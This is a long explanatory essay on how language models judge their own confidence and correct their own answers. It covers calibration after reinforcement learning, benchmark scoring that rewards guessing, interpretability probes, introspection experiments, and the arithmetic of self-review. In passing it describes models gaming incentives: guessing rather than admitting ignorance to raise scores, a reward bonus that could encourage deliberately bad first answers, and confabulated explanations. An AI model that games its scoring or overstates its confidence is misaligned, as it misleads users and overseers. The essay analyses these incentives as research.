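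After next-token training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and is trained to favour those that score well. This no longer rewards accurate probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues also saw calibration worsen in their models, but they corrected most of the loss on several tests by dividing the model's scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two options, a temperature of 2 turns a confidence of 95% into 81%. Using one constant for all questions can't add information about any particular answer, so reinforcement learning had probably distorted the scale of the model's confidence without erasing the underlying information.

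### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They trace such inventions partly to next-token training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't memorised. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they argue, a model that has had only this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Feldman's argument about rare birds also concerned examples that are the only ones of their kind, but memorising one of those helped with later members of its group, while memorising one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's.

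They also proved a link between writing errors and failing to recognise them. Take a mixture of half valid and half false statements, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If the model is calibrated and there are far more false statements than valid ones, then roughly

share of errors in what it writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it sorts wrongly.

A model that misclassifies 10% of statements should produce errors at least 20% of the time. This holds only for models whose probabilities match those of their training text. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything.

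Later training could teach a language model to do the same, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how models are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose that two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of them right by luck and scores 70, despite making 30 false statements.

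Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is zero when p equals t. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

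| Probability that the answer is right | Expected score without a deduction | Expected score with a deduction of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If wrong answers lose no points, even a guess with little chance of being right is worth making. If each wrong answer lost three points, the model that guessed on 40 questions would score 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the one that answered "I don't know" would still score 60.

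This is an argument about incentives, and a leaderboard doesn't change a model's parameters by itself. A benchmark affects a model more directly when developers train on it. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where any response without the right number gets no reward, so admitting ignorance is treated the same as a wrong answer.

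If rewards cause the guessing, different rewards should reduce it, and there is some evidence that they do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which about 3% of the material trained the model to answer factual questions when it knew the answer and decline them otherwise. The model learned to decline selectively. The report also warns that a model that declines too often is safe but unhelpful.

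### How recent models score

The testing company Artificial Analysis uses this kind of deduction in its test of factual knowledge, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and a refusal counts as zero. By Kalai and colleagues' formula, a one-point deduction makes guessing worthwhile when a model is more than 50% confident in its answer.

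When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), which means they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a later version without the questions that had become too easy. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly and declines to answer, or gets only partly right, the other 9%. This is a large improvement in a year, but when the model doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

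Two versions of Gemini 4 do so only 4% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. However, the next lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A low rate therefore shows that a model is cautious, but we also need to know how many questions it answers correctly to tell whether it is cautious about the right ones.

Another way to test confidence is to ask for a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for an answer and the probability that it was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The measure was the Brier score, the average of

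(stated probability − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options while always stating 25% gives 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103. Five of the models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, mostly because it was far too confident about the puzzles and the words. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

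These scores mix accuracy with confidence, so the tie between the volunteer and the best models is a little misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every question, it would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.04. The volunteer was right on only 70.5% of questions and would have scored 0.208 with a constant confidence of 70.5%, so judging which answers were likely to be wrong improved the volunteer's score much more. Some of that judgement didn't require the volunteer to assess their own knowledge, because the question about the kiosk is obviously unanswerable. These models are also older than the ones that lead the test of factual knowledge.

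### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A refusal could come from the wording of a question or from something inside the model that registers a lack of knowledge. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of Google models whose parameters are public. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then broke the activations down into features and gave each feature a score:

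(share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active).

A few features in the middle layers had high scores for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another, which marked unknown names, was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-name features were also more active on songs released after the models' training data ended.

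The interventions show that the chat version of the model uses this information. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. When they boosted the unknown-name feature, the model refused nearly all of them, and it also declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it refused much less often. Boosting the known-name feature had a smaller effect on refusals but made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in a Llama model.

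The unknown-name feature works partly by weakening the attention that later layers normally use to retrieve facts about the name. The researchers found all these features in the version of the model trained only to predict text, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response, refusal.

Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a reply such as "I can't answer that" are active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question. A well-known name activates "known-answer" features, which switch off the default. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers boosted the known-answer features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

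The switch can also misfire without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the prominent AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he had no part in writing. Some known-name features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they held back the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. But the features are only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and boosting the unknown-name features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan.

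This signal affects the output, but it tracks whether a name is familiar rather than whether an answer is true. It should be least useful for obscure facts about famous people, as in the Karpathy case. AlphaFold's confidence was similarly unreliable for familiar-looking proteins whose binding sites researchers had ruined.

### Activations that predict an error

A signal about whether the answer itself is right would be more useful. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They let the models answer freely, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes to predict the mark from the models' activations.

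It made a large difference where they read the activations. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only the word "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right, and the signal was strongest there. For one Mistral model, the AUCs were:

| Method | Trivia | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
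| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe on the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The pronoun column shows why a model's internal signal of error and its reports of error need separate tests. The probe separated right from wrong answers very well, but the model did worse than chance when asked to judge its own answers. Its activations contained information about its errors that its reports did not reflect.

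The probes partly detect how hard the question is. A probe already reached 0.76 at the end of a trivia question, before the model had written anything. The rise to 0.85 at the answer is better evidence of a signal about the particular answer.

The probes transferred badly between tasks. A probe trained on one dataset usually did better than chance on the others, but Orgad and colleagues counted a probe as successful even if its signal pointed the wrong way on the new task, and the model's output scores alone could achieve most of the remaining success. Transfer was better between tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. They conclude that a model has several separate signals for different kinds of correctness. A user who checked a model's common-sense reasoning with a trivia probe would be relying on the wrong signal. They suggest training probes on more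 varied data, and cite work by Bürger and colleagues as an example. The output that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia also had trouble staying calibrated on new tasks.

Consistent errors were also harder to recognise than others. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. A probe's AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it kept giving the same wrong answer. The model may represent a mistake it makes consistently much like something it has learned correctly. Models trained on a consistent false rule likewise showed no preference for the truth.

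In a final experiment, a probe chose the best of the 30 answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions for which the model had no preference for the right answer. Orgad and colleagues take this to mean that a model can encode the right answer and still give a wrong one. The evidence also fits a narrower reading, that the activations reflect recognition of a right answer the model has already written. The probe examined each answer only after the model had produced it, so the result doesn't show that the right answer was present inside the model while it was writing the wrong one.

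### Planting a thought

To find out whether a model can report its internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by creating them. The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for many other words. The remainder represents bread.
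2. Tell the model that researchers may plant a thought in its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the pattern for bread to the activations at one layer while the model replies.
4. Count a success only if the model reports a planted thought before it mentions bread, and then names it correctly.

The order in the last step matters because a model that had already written about bread could infer the planted thought from its own text. Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through internal activity, not through words the model has already written. The model should also represent that it is in that state, and not just be more likely to say "bread". Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds was false, so it fails the accuracy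 condition.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in these tests, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. None of the models that Anthropic had released gave a false alarm in 100 trials without a planted concept. Planting a concept did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, so the patterns weren't just pushing it towards agreement. In one failed trial with the pattern for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey didn't explain the set-up and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed.

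Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can detect its errors. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, again "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey also planted the pattern for bread in the activations that preceded the word, the model often said the word was intended, and sometimes made up a reason. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activations, which it could use to detect a word it had not been about to write. This wouldn't help with an ordinary factual error, because a model that writes a false date was about to write that date.

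*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the planting experiment on models with public parameters and traced how they detect a planted concept. In Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, features called gates promote the answer "No" by default. Other features respond to unusual activity and suppress the gates, which lets the model answer "Yes". Claude's refusals work similarly, in that evidence switches off a default reply. The model uses largely separate parts in later layers to name the concept, so it can detect a planted concept but misidentify it.

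The ability comes from later training. Before chat training, Gemma answered yes in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was anything to detect. In OLMo, another open model, training to imitate good answers did not produce the ability, which appeared when training began to use pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected.

Training also appears to suppress some of the ability. The chat version of Gemma detected 10.8% of planted concepts in one comparison, with no false alarms. After the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusals, it detected 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of trials. That is a clear gain in a test where half the trials contain a planted concept, but most of the model's reports would be false alarms if planted concepts were rare. Adding a single pattern of activations, which the researchers trained to improve detection, raised detection of new concepts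 by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

Low stated confidence is the nearest thing to a report of an error, and there is evidence that training can connect it to the hidden signal. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained to state its confidence after reasoning through a question, with a penalty for confident mistakes. The average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 38 percentage points to 5. Its Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Stating the same confidence every time would have scored 0.23 at best, so the model's stated confidence did help to tell right answers from wrong ones. The change was mainly in the last layers, and the researchers conclude that the signal was already there and that training improved how the model put it into words. Accuracy hardly changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%,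 so the model still made nearly as many mistakes, but it now usually stated low confidence when it made them.

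## When a language model checks its own answers

To correct a wrong answer, a model has to detect that the answer is wrong, find the faulty step and fix it. Probes that distinguish right answers from wrong ones are relevant only to detecting the error.

Self-correction also depends on what evidence the model has. In intrinsic self-correction, it has only the question and its own earlier answer. A failed software test, a search result or a proof checker adds evidence that the model didn't have when it answered. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) shows how much such evidence can matter for speech transcripts. When a model revised its own drafts from the text alone, it made changes that counted as mistakes in 12.8% to 31.9% of the error-free drafts, depending on the collection of recordings. When it also had the recording, it did so in 1.0% to 2.6%. It repaired slightly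 fewer real mistakes with the recording, so the advantage came from leaving correct text alone. Some of these percentages are based on only a few error-free drafts.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that a share p of a model's first answers are right. A review fixes a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. The accuracy after the review is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c,

which is higher than p only if

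(1 − p)c > pb.

With p = 0.9, c = 0.3 and b = 0.05, a model reviewing its answers to 1,000 questions fixes 30 of the 100 wrong answers but spoils 45 of the 900 right ones, so its accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.885. This happens even though the model is six times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. If only 500 of the first answers had been right, the model would have fixed 150 and spoiled 25 at the same rates, raising its accuracy from 0.5 to 0.625. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and notes that it matters most for models that already answer most questions correctly.

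The condition can also be written as p < c/(b + c). In the example, the right-hand side is 0.857. If the two rates stayed the same in every round, repeated reviews would bring the accuracy closer and closer to 0.857, whether it started above or below. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) cites work by Liu and Meng that models repeated revision this way. The more accurate a model already is, the smaller the share of right answers a review can spoil and still raise accuracy. At 99% accuracy, a review that fixes 30% of the wrong answers has to spoil fewer than about 0.3% of the right ones.

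### Reasoning that got worse

Early studies reported that models improved their reasoning by reviewing it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the gains depended on outside help. Their procedure had three steps. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote down any problems, and then answered again with those comments in view. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

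| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2, school mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The earlier studies used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. That sets b to zero, so a review can't lower the score. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Part of that rise could come from elimination, since the questions are multiple-choice and each "wrong" rules out an option.

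The large drop without this help probably also has to do with the answer options. The wrong ones often sound relevant, and asking the model to look for problems can push it towards one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. After one review, Llama-2 scored 43.5% in mathematics when the researchers asked it to report serious problems and 58.0% when they asked it only to verify the answer. But no wording they tried brought a model above its first score.

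Some other reported gains came from poorly explained original requests. In one writing task, the instructions for the review explained the requirements better than the original request had. When Huang and colleagues moved the better explanation into the original request, the model's first attempts scored 81.8, higher than the earlier study's score after review. Having the model review those attempts lowered the score to 75.1.

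They also tried a debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to the mathematics problems. The debate reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses in total, less than the 88.2% reached by taking the most common of nine independent answers.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

These experiments don't show whether the models failed at finding mistakes or at fixing them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested the two separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 worked answers that Google's PaLM 2 had given to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects as people swap them, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one answer, the model was sorting four words and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly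 about where such mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly located the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases.

When the researchers asked about each step separately, the models located more mistakes but also raised more false alarms on answers that had none. Even if a check has only a small chance of a false alarm, it will often produce one when it runs on 20 steps.

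The researchers then supplied the true location of each mistake. A program returned to that step, had PaLM 2 rewrite it until it changed, and let the model finish from there. On the problems about swapped objects, this fixed 43.9% of the wrong answers. Returning to a random step fixed only 20.4%, so the gain didn't come just from trying again. The procedure also made 6.7% of the right answers wrong, which can happen when a model reaches a right answer through a faulty step and then redoes that step.

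Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The fall is probably exaggerated, because a model that is almost always right should have fewer faulty steps behind its right answers. They also simulated error locations that were sometimes wrong. On most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers spoiled once 60% to 70% of the locations were correct. By the formula, this guarantees a net gain in accuracy only when no more than half the first answers are right.

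Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, seems to contradict this, because the abstract reports that hints about location hurt every model. The difference lies in where the hints came from. Tyen and colleagues supplied true locations, while Li had each model guess the location of its own error and then gave it that guess. The results also differ from the abstract:

| Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint |
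|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 30 | 5 | 8 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, both old models, did worse with the hints, while DeepSeek did slightly better. Thirty errors are too few to establish an effect either way. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 15 of its 148 wrong answers as wrong but fixed 43 without a hint, which suggests that it often solved the problem again and got a different result.

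Li concludes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to fix. The experiment included only wrong answers, so it can't show whether reviewing all the answers would have helped. A full review would have raised GPT-3.5's score if it changed fewer than 45 of the model's 332 right answers (13.6%) to wrong ones. For DeepSeek, the limit was four of 470.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that some later models still had trouble locating mistakes in mathematics solutions, even when they were given a correct solution.

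### The same error in someone else's words

A model might miss an error in its own text because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it there. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error both in a user's message, which the model answers, and in the model's own unfinished reply, which it continues. When a user asked for 1 + 1 and proposed 3 as the answer, one model replied that this was incorrect and explained why. When the 3 was in its own reply, the same model ended the reply without correcting it.

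Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same error in a user's text).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when errors are in its own text rather than a user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's text and 20% of those in its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning before they answer. Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 97% on school mathematics.

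Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, with no further training. Tsui also averaged the difference in activations between the two conditions and subtracted it from the activations of two small models as they processed errors in their own text. The models then corrected more of these errors, while a random change of the same size generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the activations in the same direction as this subtraction, so it must work in another way.

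The two conditions differ in the task as well as in whose error it is, because the model writes a fresh reply to a user's message but continues an unfinished reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects. The benchmark also contains only errors, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, which is the other half of the break-even condition.

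Tsui inserted most of the errors artificially. When the models were shown their own errors as if a user had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They knew enough to catch at least that many, but the blind spot may explain only a small part of ordinary mistakes, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will miss an error whether it appears in the model's own answer or in a user's message.

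### Learning to correct by seeing corrections

Tsui thinks the blind spot arises because people rarely leave their mistakes in finished text. In ordinary collections of example answers for training chat models, the median answer contained no expressions such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before giving a final answer, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot. When Tsui briefly trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 answers from such a collection, its blind spot shrank by 76%. The improvement carried over to mathematics problems, although very few of the training answers were about mathematics.

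In another part of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, training models only on artificial word problems. A typical problem is to work out how many backpacks a school has from a set of interrelated statements about its classrooms. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the calculations easy. The most common mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out the others it depends on.

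In a model trained only on correct solutions, a probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. When the model started calculating one too early, the probe flagged the mistake about 60% of the time. The researchers had a program send the model back to rewrite a sentence whenever the probe detected an error. On one group of hard problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Rewriting relied on chance, so it often took several attempts, and each false alarm or missed error still did harm.

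Training on corrections worked much better. The researchers inserted false starts into the solutions, each followed by a marker that meant "go back" and then by a correct step. When they did this at half the possible places, accuracy on the same problems rose from 78% to 94%, although the model had trained on the same amount of text and therefore on fewer problems. The model seldom copied the false starts. When a fifth of the possible places contained one, it went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, because a correct step was still the more likely continuation. It learned what to do after an error, much as the orbit networks learned to recover from drift by training on noisy histories.

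The timing of this training mattered. After a model had been trained on correct solutions alone, lightly adjusting a small number of its parameters did not teach it to correct itself, even with plenty of examples. The same kind of adjustment worked when Tsui used it on Llama. This is probably because Llama's huge training text included people correcting themselves, so it already had the skill and only needed to apply it, whereas the training data for the word-problem models had contained no corrections.

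### Rewarding a better second answer

Training ordinary language models on examples of corrections can also fail to teach them to correct themselves. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) give two reasons in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. A model trained on corrections of old mistakes may not be able to fix the different mistakes it makes after training. It may also learn to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, which scores just as well in training. One of their models scored 55.0% on both attempts and never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

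Their own method, SCoRe, has two stages. At first it rewards the second answer while keeping the first answers close to those of the original model, so that there are mistakes left to fix. Then it rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer).

With α = 2, the second answer gets a reward of 1 + 2 = 3 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if it keeps a right one, and −2 if it replaces a right one with a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues used an answer checker to calculate these rewards during training, but the model didn't have the checker when they tested it.

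They report fixed and spoiled answers as shares of all problems. Converted to the rates c and b, the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics are:

| | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answers fixed (c) | Right answers spoiled (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. If the repair rate had stayed at 10%, the second answers would still have been about 2.5 points better than the first.

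When α is above 1, the bonus makes a wrong answer followed by a right one earn more in total than two right ones, so training could encourage bad first answers. This evidently didn't happen on a large scale in mathematics, since first answers improved. On a programming test, first answers were slightly worse than the original model's (52.4% correct against 53.7%), a difference of only about two problems. Second answers reached 64.6%.

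Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to revise its answers without a separate reward for revision. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of its reasoning model R1, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts that the model's answers became longer during training and that it started to reconsider what it had written, often after words such as "wait", which DeepSeek called an "aha moment". Training rewarded any working that ended in a right answer, so the model could earn more reward by noticing and fixing its mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1 itself on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning before the reinforcement learning.

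### Where a second look helps

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared review methods on seven tests and found average gains on most of them. On questions that require combining several facts, one method, Reflexion, lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points when the model worked alone. It raised accuracy by 7 points when the model could use outside tools. Reasoning models gained little from any added review, perhaps because they had already done most of their checking before answering.

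The largest average gain, almost 13 points, was on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. But the models' first answers scored only 18.6% there, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered that score, possibly the wording of the request or the format of the answers, so the gain may not reflect corrected reasoning.

A year after that, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks according to how easily a model could check an answer. The easiest to check was satisfiability, in which the model has to make every part of a logical formula true. Take

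(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

Setting A and C to true and B to false works, as anyone can confirm by checking the three brackets. Finding such a setting can be much harder. With 20 letters there are over a million combinations, but checking one still takes only a single pass through the formula.

Reviewing their answers improved all five models' accuracy on this task. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, correcting nearly three quarters of its wrong answers without changing any right ones to wrong. Each model changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of all questions, compared with up to 13.25% on the harder reasoning and knowledge tests.

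On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%, so its accuracy rose by about one point. More than a quarter of its initially right answers became wrong. In a clue-giving word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 99% of the time and ended up with a lower score.

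These newer results don't overturn the earlier ones. Huang and colleagues tested older models, mostly on questions where the model had no simple way to check its answer. Stav and colleagues compared a reviewed answer only with a single first answer. A review takes two or three times as much computation, and they didn't test whether using the same computation for a vote among independent answers would have worked better.

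Checking helps most when it is easier than producing the answer. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Checking a person's birthday, however, requires the same fact as producing it. A model that doesn't know the date can't get it by reasoning further, but it could find it with a search engine.

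### A correct definition and a wrong example

A model could also have the knowledge it needs for a check and fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could both define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it had to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme.

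The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They were wrong on just over a quarter of the questions about whether a given example fitted the concept, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.

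The argument depends on people misunderstanding things in consistent ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake when writing one. An exam can therefore test a person's understanding with a few questions. If a model's mistakes don't follow this pattern, the same exam is much weaker evidence of its understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call the false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages.

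However, no group of people took the same test. The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But other items required judging whether posts on an internet forum showed a particular psychological bias, and many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would probably disagree with an expert about some of those.

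In another of their experiments, a model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged in a separate conversation whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. A contradiction means that either the example or the judgement is wrong, so a model that revised every example it rejected would spoil some good ones.

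DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, yet it failed 39% of the tasks that required an example and 52% of the editing tasks. The tasks were not identical, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model can be almost perfectly consistent while misapplying a concept. Such a model would miss most of its mistakes when reviewing its own answers.

### Checking proofs

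Proofs are a good test for self-checking, since a right final answer is not enough and every step has to follow. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. They trained the model to assess its own work in three steps:

1. Mathematicians graded a collection of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's flaws and predicts its grade.
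2. A verifier could get the grade right and still invent the flaws. So the researchers trained another model to judge whether the flaws on its list were real, and used its verdicts in the verifier's training.
3. They trained a model to write a proof followed by an assessment of that proof, and rewarded both parts.

The reward in the last step was 0.76 × (grade of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the assessment), where an assessment scored well if it predicted the right grade and named real flaws. This gives:

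| Proof | The model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Complete | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | Fatally flawed, with the real flaws | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | Complete | 0 |

The model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for hiding it, and the highest reward for a correct proof. This scheme rewards a model for recognising that it has failed, unlike the tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

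For the hardest problems, the trained model wrote 64 proofs and checked each 64 times. It then used the criticisms to rewrite the best ones, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on the model's own grading. Shao and colleagues also report that the model usually found the real flaws in the proofs it couldn't complete.

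Repeated checks can catch most flaws if each check has some independent chance of catching them. With a chance of only 5% per check, a flaw would get through all 64 checks about 3.8% of the time (0.95⁶⁴ = 0.038). But if the model accepts a particular false step every time, the chance per check is zero, and 64 checks are no better than one. Orgad and colleagues' probes had the same weakness, since they did much worse on questions where a model kept giving the same wrong answer. Another copy of the model won't help with such an error. A different model will help only if it doesn't make the same mistake, and models trained on much the same text may well share some mistakes.

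In DeepSeekMath-V2, the main protection against a shared mistake was the mathematicians' grades used to train the first verifier. In the last two rounds of training, the system labelled new proofs without human grades, though spot checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. If the verifier had by then consistently accepted some false step, the labels would have rewarded proofs that used it, and only a person checking the labels against the mathematics could have noticed.

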